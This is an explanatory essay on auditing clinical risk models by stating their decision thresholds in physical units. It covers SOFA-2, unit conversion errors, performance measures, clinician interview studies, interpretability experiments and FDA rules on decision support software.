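# Decision thresholds in physical units: auditing clinical risk models against guideline values

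## Measurements, risk scores and thresholds in medicine

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses measurements such as blood pressure or the level of a substance in the blood to estimate how likely a patient is to, for example, have a heart attack within ten years, develop kidney failure or die in hospital. Hospitals use these models to decide whom to watch more closely and whom to treat. Some are short checklists that a nurse can score by hand. Others run inside the electronic health record and combine too many inputs for anyone to follow at the bedside.

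An estimate becomes advice only when someone sets a threshold, the value at which the recommended action changes. Clinical guidelines usually state thresholds in physical units, which hospitals use to measure and chart quantities, such as millimeters of mercury (mmHg) for blood pressure and millimoles per liter (mmol/L) or milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL) for substances in the blood. A risk model's threshold is often a percentage or a value on an index with no unit. A threshold audit expresses a model's thresholds in physical units, compares them with published guideline values and explains the differences.

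### From a measurement to an alert

A hypothetical 54-year-old woman comes to hospital with pneumonia. Her mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in her arteries over a heartbeat, is 58 mmHg. Her lactate, which tends to build up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, is 3.1 mmol/L. Her creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, is 1.9 mg/dL. She may have sepsis, which *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection.

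Suppose the hospital runs a simple model, also invented, for the risk of death. It is a logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted measurements and converts the sum into a probability:

log-odds = 0.8 − 0.06 × MAP + 0.5 × lactate + 0.4 × creatinine

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Her values give 0.8 − 3.48 + 1.55 + 0.76 = −0.37, which converts to a probability of 41%. The software might show this probability or convert it into an index from 0 to 100, for instance by ranking her against past patients, so that an index of 92 means 92% of them had a lower risk. If the figure passes a limit, a nurse gets an alert.

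There are three places on this path where a threshold can sit:

- A measurement threshold applies to one measured quantity, in physical units, such as lactate above 2 mmol/L.
- A score threshold applies to a model's unitless output, such as an index above 85.
- A risk threshold applies to the predicted probability, such as a 30% risk of death.

The woman with pneumonia is past all of these, so the choice makes no difference to her alert. It does make a difference to anyone who asks how low her lactate would have to be for the alert to stop. A measurement threshold on lactate answers the question directly. Under the risk threshold the answer depends on her blood pressure and creatinine as well, and no single lactate value corresponds to 30% for every patient. An index of 85 is a further step away, because its meaning depends on which past patients went into the ranking, and a hurried reader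 can easily take it for an 85% risk. (Where to put a risk threshold is a separate matter, which turns on how many false alarms a missed case is worth.)

### Points scores

Points scores are the form of risk model most clinicians already know. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which intensive care units use to grade organ failure, divides measurements into bands at a few fixed values. Each of six organ systems gets 0 to 4 points depending on the patient's band, for a total of 0 to 24.

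Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, published the first revision of the SOFA score in almost 30 years. In SOFA-2, a MAP below 70 mmHg earns one point if the patient is on no drugs to support blood pressure or the heart, and a creatinine above 1.20 and up to 2.0 mg/dL also earns one. The woman with pneumonia therefore has 2 points, if her other organs work normally. Her lactate adds no points because it is not part of the score. Ryoo (2025), in *Updated Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, proposed that emergency medicine researchers study adding lactate.

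The total also has a threshold. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria, which use the original SOFA, an infected patient whose total rises by 2 points or more has sepsis. Singer and colleagues estimate the risk of death at that threshold to be about 10%. The original SOFA also gives the invented patient 2 points. A points score thus has thresholds for the individual measurements and another for the total, and anyone with the printed table can see both.

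Experts chose the cutoffs of the original SOFA by consensus. For SOFA-2, a panel proposed values and the researchers compared them with those found by classification trees, an algorithm that searches for the cut points that best separate patients who died from patients who lived. Where the data and the experts disagreed, a committee decided, and its rules put describing organ dysfunction accurately ahead of improving prediction. This fits the purpose of SOFA, which its creators meant to describe organ dysfunction rather than to forecast outcomes, as Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*.

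Researchers now also generate such scores automatically. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, had language models propose yes-or-no rules and kept those that passed statistical checks on patient data. Each rule *r* is worth one point, the score is the sum *S* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ, and the advice changes when *S* reaches a whole number τ. One of their checklists estimates the risk of death in cystic fibrosis and labels a patient high-risk at 2 points. It gives one point if FEV₁, a measure of lung function, is at or below 50% of the predicted value, and another if it is at or below 30%. A patient at 28% gets both points and is high-risk whatever the other answers are. FEV₁ at 30% of predicted is therefore a measurement threshold that is sufficient by itself for the high-risk label, although this is not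 written in the checklist. A reader can work it out quickly because there are so few rules.

### Reference limits and decision limits

Laboratory reports usually print a reference interval beside each result. The edge of that interval is different from a decision limit, which is a value clinicians use to diagnose or treat. As Gounden and Moodley (2025) explained in *What's in a number*, a reference interval usually covers 95% of the results from a group of presumably healthy people, ideally at least 120 of them, so one healthy person in 20 falls outside it. Clinicians associate a decision limit with a disease or the risk of a specific bad outcome, based on clinical studies or expert agreement.

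Data from healthy volunteers are enough to establish a reference interval, but according to *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data*, a decision limit requires results from people who are ill, which makes it harder to estimate. *Decision Limits and Reference Limits*, from the German clinical chemistry society DGKL, lists "action limits" as a further category, for values tied to a specific action.

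Confusing reference intervals with decision limits has practical effects. *Unsupervised Descriptive Phenotyping of Cardiometabolic Laboratory Patterns from a Routine Five-Analyte Panel* describes a rule system that comments on routine blood results. Flags at the edges of the population reference intervals missed 70% of one pattern involving triglycerides and HDL cholesterol, and a single guideline rule covered more of it than all those flags combined. The decision limit is the relevant comparison for an audit of thresholds, since a threshold is by definition a point where the action changes.

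### Some current guideline values

A guideline value is a published measurement threshold used as the reference in an audit. The table below lists five. The blood pressure value comes from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which issues international guidelines for sepsis care. The glucose values come from the American Diabetes Association's standards for 2026, *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025).

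| Measurement | Value | What changes there | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure | 65 mmHg | Initial target for blood pressure treatment in septic shock | Surviving Sepsis Campaign |
| Lactate | above 2 mmol/L (18 mg/dL) | One of the criteria for septic shock | Singer and colleagues |
| Fasting glucose | 100–125 mg/dL (5.6–6.9 mmol/L) | Prediabetes | American Diabetes Association |
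| Fasting glucose | 126 mg/dL (7.0 mmol/L) or more | Diabetes | American Diabetes Association |
| Creatinine | above 1.20 mg/dL (110 μmol/L) | First kidney point in SOFA-2 | Ranzani and colleagues |

Most of these values come with conditions. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign accepts a range of about 5 mmHg around the MAP target because clinicians can't hold a patient's MAP at exactly 65 mmHg. For patients aged 65 or older, it suggests a target of 60 to 65 mmHg. The lactate value identifies septic shock only in patients who have had enough fluid and still need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to keep MAP at 65 mmHg or above. Its source, from 2016, is the oldest in the table. The campaign's 2026 recommendation on repeated lactate tests applies to patients with "elevated lactate" but gives no number for it, so the 2016 definition is still the source for one. In November 2025, Lobo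 and colleagues still treated that definition as the one used in research.

A single fasting glucose result of 126 mg/dL is enough to diagnose diabetes only if the patient has unmistakable signs of high blood sugar; otherwise the diagnosis requires two abnormal results. Gounden and Moodley noted that the World Health Organization puts the upper limit of normal fasting glucose at 6.1 mmol/L, not 5.6. Unlike the other cutoffs, the creatinine cutoff grades organ function and is not a point at which treatment starts.

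### Units and unit errors

American laboratories mostly report glucose and creatinine in mg/dL, and many other countries use SI units, the international system. The first kind of figure is a mass and the second is a count of molecules, so the conversion factor depends on how heavy the molecule is. A mole of glucose weighs about 180 grams, and it follows that:

glucose in mmol/L = glucose in mg/dL ÷ 18.0, so 126 mg/dL is 7.0 mmol/L

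A mole of creatinine weighs about 113 grams, and laboratories report it in micromoles, which are a thousand times smaller than millimoles:

creatinine in μmol/L = creatinine in mg/dL × 88.4, so 1.9 mg/dL is 168 μmol/L

Published tables round these figures, and the rounding can move a threshold. SOFA-2 equates 1.20 mg/dL of creatinine with 110 μmol/L (the exact figure is 106) and 2.0 mg/dL with 170 μmol/L (the exact figure is 177). A patient at 108 μmol/L therefore gets no kidney points in a hospital that uses SI units, but one point in a hospital that uses mg/dL. A patient at 172 μmol/L gets two points in SI units and one in mg/dL.

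Giving a model a value in the wrong unit can cause a much larger error. The invented model above has a weight of 0.4 per mg/dL of creatinine. If the record supplies 168, in μmol/L, the creatinine term rises from 0.76 to 67 and the predicted risk of death is practically 100%. Someone will probably notice that, but the reverse error is harder to catch. If the developers had built the same model for μmol/L, the weight would be 0.0045, and a creatinine of 1.9, in mg/dL, would contribute almost nothing. The patient's predicted risk would be 25% instead of 41%, which is unremarkable and below the 30% risk threshold, so no alert would go out.

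Range checks help, but the score also depends on how the system handles rejected values. In the SOFA-2 study, Ranzani and colleagues treated implausible values as missing, and the score's general rule is to give 0 points for a value missing on the first day. Both choices are sensible for research on millions of records. A live system using the same rules would presumably reject a creatinine of 168 µmol/L mislabeled as "168 mg/dL" and then score the kidneys as normal. The patient should get 1 point, and would get 3 without the range check.

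### Measures of performance

Studies of risk models report a few standard measures, all of which can be illustrated with one small table. A hypothetical model sorts 1,000 patients into three groups and gives everyone in a group the same predicted risk of death.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
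| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

With a risk threshold of 30%, only the bottom group of 100 patients triggers an alert. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event who trigger an alert, here 50 of the 100 who died, or 50%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event who do not trigger one, here 850 of 900, or 94%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 50 of 100, or 50%. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 5%, sensitivity rises to 90%, specificity drops to 54%, and positive predictive value drops to 18% (90 of 500 alerts).

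Positive predictive value also depends on how common the event is. On a ward where 1% of patients die, only about 8% of alerts would be correct at the same 50% sensitivity and 94% specificity.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counted as half. It does not depend on any one threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The patient who died had the higher predicted risk in 62,100 pairs, and 21,800 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is (62,100 + 10,900) / 90,000 = 0.81.

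The AUROC summarizes how a model ranks patients, so it gives no information about where the model's thresholds lie. For example, Ranzani and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.79 for SOFA-2, the revised version of SOFA, and 0.77 for the original, with overlapping margins of error. Yet in a database of 289,000 American patients, only 49% had the same total under both versions; 40% had a lower total under SOFA-2 and 11% had a higher one. Some of that shift comes from new rules about drugs and devices rather than new cutoffs on measurements, but both kinds of change would have been hard to detect from the AUROC alone.

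Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. The model in the table is perfectly calibrated. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 10%, exactly 10% died, and the same holds in the other groups. If a programming error halves every prediction, to 1%, 5% and 25%, the ranking of patients is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.81. But no patient reaches the 30% risk threshold any more, so the alerts stop.

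## The argument for stating thresholds in physical units, and whether clinicians ask for it

The case for stating a model's thresholds in physical units has four premises:

1. Clinicians act on measured quantities that have known guideline values.
2. To review a model, one must know at which values its advice changes.
3. When those values are in physical units, a disagreement with a guideline shows as a plain difference.
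4. Such differences often reveal faults before patients come to harm.

*Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators* (Deng, Cong and colleagues, 2026) makes most of the case for stating thresholds in physical units. Its method searches patient data for a formula with explicit thresholds, then converts those thresholds back into the units used in patients' charts.

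### How well the premises hold

Intensive care already uses measurement thresholds. In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (Barry, Purdue and colleagues, 2026), a nurse in a cardiothoracic unit described an alarm that gets louder and faster when MAP drops below 60 mmHg. Doctors use such values for slower decisions too. In *Expectations of Intensive Care Physicians Regarding an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Popoff, Cabon and colleagues (2025) asked 171 intensive care physicians, nearly all in France, what makes them take a patient off continuous dialysis. The most common answer, given by 73%, was the return of urine output above a certain volume.

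But few decisions depend on a single value. For *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, Boland and Lehmann (2010) recruited 58 glaucoma specialists to judge cases of ocular hypertension, a raised pressure inside the eye that can lead to glaucoma. Only two said they treat everyone with a pressure above 21 mmHg. Some decisions also have no guideline value. French guidelines contain no standard protocol for stopping continuous dialysis, which is one reason Popoff and colleagues want to build a model for it. An auditor could extract a urine threshold from that model but would have no guideline value to compare it with.

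The second premise is easiest to defend with an example. A hospital choosing between two models that rank patients equally well would want to know if one typically sends an alert at a lactate of 2 mmol/L and the other at 5. The first will alert nurses to many mildly ill patients, and the second will not alert them until a patient is very ill.

Still, a hospital doesn't need thresholds in physical units to review a model. It can, for instance, count false alarms and compare predicted with observed risk. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025), a checklist for explanations of clinical AI, recommends finding the inputs that contributed most to the model's wrong predictions and seeing how they differ from those behind the correct ones.

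Many models also have no single threshold to report for a given measurement. In the invented pneumonia model from the previous section, the woman with a MAP of 58 mmHg and a creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL crosses the 30% risk threshold at a lactate of 2.1 mmol/L. A patient with a MAP of 75 and a creatinine of 1.0 crosses it at 4.9. Each lactate value is a conditional threshold, the value of one measurement at which the advice changes while the patient's other inputs stay fixed. A reviewer would need to look at a range of patients before generalizing about the model's lactate threshold.

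Readers can compare a threshold in physical units with a guideline value by subtracting one from the other. If a model's advice changes at a MAP of 70 mmHg and the guideline value is 65, the difference is 5 mmHg, and an intensive care nurse can judge whether 5 mmHg matters. Nobody can make this comparison with an index threshold of 85, because no guideline uses the index.

The difference is clear but may be hard to interpret, because 65 mmHg is a treatment target and a model that predicts death could reasonably have a different threshold. Percentage differences are also hard to compare across measurements. Deng and colleagues put a threshold in their best category if it is within 10% of the guideline value. For a MAP of 65 mmHg, that allows 6.5 mmHg either way. For an oxygen saturation of 92%, it allows about 9 percentage points, so a threshold of 83% would qualify, although that saturation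 is dangerously low for most patients.

Deng and colleagues give one clear example of a fault that physical units make easy to spot. One of their thresholds for triglycerides, a blood fat, was near 30 mg/dL, against a guideline value of 150. Almost everyone is above 30, so the threshold separated almost nobody, and a reviewer could discard it at a glance. Some unit errors should be just as visible, such as a creatinine threshold of "150 mg/dL", which is far above anything a clinician would expect to see.

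The word "often" is the weakest part of the fourth premise, because one fault does not establish a rate. The triglyceride fault turned up in survey data, with no patient's care at stake, and Deng and colleagues interpret several other large differences as reasonable choices for the task. A model can also match every guideline value and fail for another reason. A clinician in the study by Barry and colleagues recalled sepsis alerts at other hospitals that arrived about four hours after the patient's condition changed, and a list of thresholds would not have shown this delay.

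### What clinicians ask for

Deng and colleagues suggest that clinicians and regulators may want a model's turning points stated in physical units. They cite two general papers on medical AI from 2019, a roadmap for responsible machine learning and a review of the field, but neither is a survey of what clinicians or regulators want. Later they write that stakeholders do ask these questions, again without a survey or interviews to support the claim.

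Clinicians interviewed by researchers mostly talked about percentages. Ouaret Sorr and Ryland (2026), in *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, interviewed 15 clinicians in Britain's National Health Service about a tool that estimates the risk of suicide in the 6 and 12 months after self-harm. Eleven preferred a percentage to a category such as "low risk". The clinicians did not agree on which percentage should prompt action, and supported local thresholds that take account of a service's capacity and its patients. They also wanted guidance on how to read the figures, and responded well to an explanation of the form "of 100 patients with this profile, X would die by suicide within six months".

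However, OxSATS is a poor test of the case for physical units, because its inputs are mostly yes-or-no facts, such as a history of psychiatric illness, and few could be stated in a unit like mmHg. The interviews show that these clinicians prefer percentages to labels, but those were the only two options they had.

The dialysis survey is more informative because urine output and blood results do have units. About 75% of the physicians wanted the model to give a percentage of certainty. Their median limits for the probability of success were 50%, below which they would not consider stopping dialysis, and 80%, above which they would. These physicians use urine volume in their own decisions, but the question asked for probabilities, so they could not have answered in milliliters. Popoff and colleagues estimate a response rate of about 6% and suspect that some respondents swapped the two limits.

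Staff in the cardiothoracic unit agreed even less. The 14 whom Barry and colleagues interviewed said an alert needed anywhere from 75% to 100% confidence to be useful, and one physician would ignore any alert below 99.999999%. Risk thresholds can confuse patients too. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (2026), patients had trouble understanding why a tool recommended a mental health referral at a risk above 30%, and one asked about "those people in the middle".

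The best evidence that clinicians want something like a threshold is another answer in the dialysis survey, in which 95% of the physicians said it was important to understand the criteria behind a prediction. A list of cutoffs would meet that wish, but so would a list of the most influential inputs, which is closer to what the cardiothoracic staff described. One nurse's idea of a helpful explanation, which included no cutoff, was that a patient might develop a pressure injury because the patient had eaten poorly for a week, was moving less and had certain laboratory results.

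Some clinicians want information that a fixed threshold cannot give. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 Australian intensive care clinicians for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, and ten asked for timely, actionable data such as trends in vital signs. A lactate of 3 mmol/L means something different when it is falling than when it is rising.

Rahman and colleagues also showed the clinicians alerts with two conflicting explanations, each from a different method. The conflict didn't bother them much as long as the alert was right. They trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and expected to need explanations less as they got used to a tool. Every alert in the exercise was correct, so the exercise doesn't show how they would have used an explanation to question a wrong one.

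Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, came closest to asking what should be on a model's label. They interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts, and showed them three existing formats for describing a model. The clinicians wanted to know which patients the model was trained on, how sensitive and specific it was at thresholds relevant to treatment, and when not to use it. One gave a body mass index over 30 as an example of such a limit. This value is in physical units (kg/m²), but it marks which patients the model is for, not where its advice changes. Mingels and colleagues report no request for the model's own cutoffs.

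None of these researchers asked directly whether clinicians would like to see measurement thresholds. People seldom request something they have never been offered, so demand may exist but is untested. Deng and colleagues argue that such thresholds would be useful, but they have no evidence that anyone is asking for them.

### Thresholds that clinicians use without stating them

Clinicians can prefer percentages without being good at using them. Boland and Lehmann cite research showing that physicians estimate individual patients' risks inaccurately, and that the thresholds they state differ from the ones they act on. Boland and Lehmann therefore inferred the thresholds from treatment decisions instead.

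Each specialist reviewed 50 simulated patients. The descriptions gave eye pressure, age, corneal thickness and other findings, but not the risk of glaucoma, which the researchers calculated separately with a published equation. The specialists rated how likely they would be to recommend treatment, and the researchers grouped the answers into "no", "unsure" and "yes". For each specialist they then fitted a model of how the answers change with the calculated risk *r*:

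P(unsure or yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁ + β*r*))

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₂ + β*r*))

The specialist's threshold is the risk at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Since P(no) is 1 minus the first expression, setting it equal to the second gives:

*r* = −(α₁ + α₂) / 2β

A hypothetical specialist with α₁ = −1, α₂ = −3 and β = 0.1 per percentage point of risk has a threshold of 4 / 0.2, or 20%. At that risk, the specialist says "yes" 27% of the time, "no" 27% of the time, and is unsure the rest of the time.

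The 56 specialists in the analysis had an average treatment threshold of a 23% risk of glaucoma over five years. The most common values were between 10% and 20%, near the 10% and 15% that earlier experts and analysts had proposed. Three specialists never recommended treatment. The researchers set the thresholds for these three halfway between the highest risk in the cases and 100%, which raised the average.

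This evidence supports both sides. The specialists worked from measurements in their usual units, and 31 of the 58 never used a risk calculator in practice, which fits the first premise. Yet a risk threshold described their decisions reasonably well, and no single measurement could have done that for most of them. Two specialists did have a measurement threshold, 21 mmHg, but the researchers excluded them from the results for not using overall risk.

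### Whether seeing inside a model helps people catch its errors

The fourth premise also depends on people noticing a visible fault. The best-known experiments on this are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which asked 3,800 laypeople, across four experiments, to estimate the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

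In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw the same apartments. A control group had no model, and everyone else saw the same predictions, some from a model with two inputs and others from a model with eight. In each of these two groups, half could see the formula with its weights and half saw only the output. Most of the test apartments were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's price for them was far too high.

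People who could see the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its good predictions any more closely, and people who could see a formula were less likely to correct the two bad ones. A second experiment with lower prices gave much the same result.

The likely reason is information overload. In the third experiment, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those with a visible formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people also saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and with the note, the disadvantage of the visible formula nearly disappeared. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reanalyzed the first two experiments, they found that people who saw all eight weights did worst on several measures.

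This is evidence against putting a formula full of thresholds on a bedside screen, but weaker evidence against a threshold audit. An auditor works before the model is in use, has time, and looks at a short list of differences from known values. That list serves a similar purpose to the note in the fourth experiment. The participants were also laypeople pricing homes, and clinicians may do better with measurements they handle every day.

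Experiments with clinicians have mostly tested explanations of single predictions, with modest results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time, and with the AI's prediction they were right 87.7% of the time. When they also saw an image highlighting what had influenced the prediction, they reached 88.5%, but the further gain was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated this experiment among the eight studies (15.7%) with a low risk of bias.

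Explanations can improve clinicians' accuracy without helping them detect the AI's errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that simply made people more trusting would also have improved accuracy. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), the researchers planted faults in the explanations for ten cases by shuffling which contribution belonged to which input, without telling the physicians. They didn't plant faults in the recommended doses, so the study tests whether bad explanations mislead people but doesn't test whether good explanations help them notice bad advice.

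Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest X-ray showing what had influenced the model.

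Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The last two figures did not differ statistically significantly, so the explanations, which were heat maps, did little to protect the clinicians from the bias.

The pneumonia model's bias was a threshold in an ordinary unit, age in years, set at 80. A heat map on an X-ray shows that only indirectly. A line reading "advice changes at age 80" would have been much easier to question, but none of the clinicians were given one, and whether it would have helped them is still unknown.

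## What regulators require to be disclosed

Deng and colleagues suggested that regulators may want a model's turning points stated in physical units. The main American and European rules on clinical software do not require this. They mostly require developers to describe a model's inputs, data and measured performance. When regulators do look at cutoffs, they usually look at those on the model's score.

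### Scores that doctors cannot verify

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, first addressed opaque scores in laboratory tests. Some new tests measured several substances or genes and used a test-specific formula to combine them into one figure, such as the risk that breast cancer would return. In September 2006 the FDA (2006) announced draft guidance on these "in vitro diagnostic multivariate index assays". The announcement loosely defined them as tests that use laboratory data and an algorithm to produce a result for diagnosing or treating disease. The agency received about 60 sets of comments. Many commenters thought the definition covered more tests than the agency had intended, according to the FDA's *Draft Guidance for Industry and Food and Drug Administration Staff* (2007), which announced a revision.

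The revised draft, the FDA's *In Vitro Diagnostic Multivariate Index Assays* (2007), has a definition in two parts. A test belongs to the category if it:

1. combines several variables into a single result for one patient, and
2. gives a result "whose derivation is non-transparent" and which the user cannot independently derive or verify.

This definition covers gene expression tests for breast cancer prognosis. It excludes the Framingham Risk Score, a long-established formula for heart disease risk, and estimated kidney filtration rate, which laboratories calculate from creatinine. Both combine several variables without a separate threshold for each. The FDA left them out because clinicians can interpret these common calculations themselves, using generally accepted medical knowledge. A formula can therefore be transparent by this standard even if nobody has worked out its thresholds in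 physical units.

The FDA proposed to address opacity by reviewing the tests rather than requiring disclosure. It was concerned that patients and clinicians were making critical decisions with these tests without independent assurance that they were valid. Under the draft, makers would have had to submit most of the tests to the agency before sale, including those that a single laboratory develops for its own use, which the agency had mostly left alone.

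The FDA never finalized the draft. In 2024 it issued a rule to regulate laboratory-developed tests as a whole, but a federal court in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025.

### The exemption for advice that clinicians can review

In December 2016 Congress wrote a similar idea into the device law through the 21st Century Cures Act. Under section 520(o)(1)(E), decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

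1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from sensors.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

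Software that fails any of the four remains a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final but non-binding guidance from January 2026, explains how the agency interprets each criterion. For the fourth, it recommends that the software or its labeling provide:

- the purpose, the intended users and the intended patients
- the inputs, with instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need
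- a plain-language account of the general approach, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
- information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected input values.

This list does not include cutoffs. The description of the general approach "could include" the logic, but the FDA's examples of an approach are as broad as "statistical modeling". A developer could probably satisfy that item without disclosing any numbers from the model.

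The agency comes closest to addressing thresholds when it discusses individual patients. It considers it helpful to show clinicians how the software's logic applied to a particular patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline. Software for end-stage kidney disease does this in one of the worked examples. If the guideline's criterion is a number, the display would include a measurement threshold, but that threshold would come from the guideline. A model that learned its thresholds from data has no such criterion to show.

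Only a few of the dozens of worked examples in the guidance include physical units: a blood pressure of 120/80 mmHg, a potassium of 4.0 mmol/L, a glucose of 95 mg/dL. These illustrate what counts as medical information, and none is a value at which advice changes. Another example is a program that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. The FDA gives no figure for "low" and assumes that the laboratory or the clinician has already set the range.

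One example helps show how much disclosure the FDA expects. A program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases at 10 sites. The decision is not urgent, and the labeling covers the program's purpose, users, patients and outputs. The program still fails the fourth criterion because the labeling does not adequately disclose the inputs and lacks details about the development and validation data, and because the clinician gets no information about the key variables behind a recommendation. The developer could fix the last problem by naming those variables, without giving any cutoffs.

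The FDA also advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the most relevant information first and offering more detail as needed. This advice is consistent with the results of the apartment-pricing experiments, and developers following it could still include a table of thresholds for auditors in the supporting documents.

### Urgent decisions fall outside the exemption

However much a developer discloses, the FDA does not apply the exemption to software for urgent decisions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The guidance includes several pairs of similar programs on either side of the line:

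| Device rules not enforced | Device rules enforced | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same, but for events in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | Urgency and type of data |
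| Care pathway for chronic low back pain | Care pathway for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Treatment plan for cognitive impairment, from diagnosis, age and other records | The same, but also analyzing brain scans | Type of data |

The programs in the left column give a single recommendation, which the FDA normally counts as failing the third criterion. But the agency chooses not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

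The invented pneumonia model, which predicts death in hospital and alerts a nurse, would probably be on the right, in the second row. Publishing its formula and every conditional threshold would not move it to the left. The guidance also gives software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. So the exemption gives developers no reason to disclose thresholds for many of the models that hospitals use on their sickest patients.

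The fourth criterion only determines which software is exempt from device regulation, so a company can still keep a score's formula secret if it submits the product for review.

Software can also count as a device if it analyzes repeated measurements. The intensive care clinicians interviewed by Rahman and colleagues wanted alerts to include trends in vital signs. But the FDA treats a series of sensor readings as a "pattern", and software that analyzes a pattern fails the first criterion. The FDA gives the example of a program that analyzes hourly oxygen and heart rate readings for signs of deterioration. The agency acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements, and it would exempt a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood panel and suggests options for intravenous fluids.

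The FDA used to be stricter about risk scores. Its 2022 guidance treated software that gives a risk score or a probability as a device, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The agency no longer does this for less urgent predictions, as the first row of the table shows. MedTech Dive also reported that hospitals were already using sepsis tools that the FDA had never reviewed.

### What the FDA required of a sepsis score

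In April 2024 the FDA (2024) authorized its first AI tool for sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, explains how the tool works.

A clinician orders the score for a patient having a blood culture for suspected sepsis. The software collects up to 22 inputs, including age, vital signs and blood tests, and runs them through 1,000 decision trees. Each tree sorts patients by whether particular inputs are above or below particular values. The model therefore contains many cut points in physical units, but it averages the trees, so no single cut point determines the result. The output is a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories.

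The FDA's summary lists the score thresholds between the categories. It also reports how many patients in each category had sepsis, or developed it within 24 hours, in a validation study at three hospitals:

| Category | Score | Interpretation | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–12.2 | Sepsis unlikely | 7 of 232 (3%) |
| Medium | 12.2–30.6 | Sepsis possible | 20 of 157 (13%) |
| High | 30.6–87.2 | Sepsis likely | 101 of 276 (37%) |
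| Very high | 87.2–100 | Sepsis very likely | 23 of 33 (70%) |

The summary also explains how Prenosis set these thresholds. It set the lowest so that half of the patients without sepsis in its training data would score above it, because about half of patients without sepsis already received antibiotics within three hours of a blood culture. The middle threshold balances sensitivity and specificity, and the highest puts the top 5% of patients in the "very high" category.

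In the validation study at the new hospitals, 144 of the 151 patients with sepsis (95%) scored above the lowest threshold, but so did 322 of the 547 without sepsis (59%, not 50%). Readers can therefore use the summary to audit the score thresholds, although none of them corresponds to a blood pressure or lactate value. Measurement thresholds enter only through the reference diagnosis, because the physicians who reviewed the cases used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which rely on SOFA.

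According to the labeling, a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis. The "high" category covers more than half of the scale and includes both a score of 31 and a score of 87.

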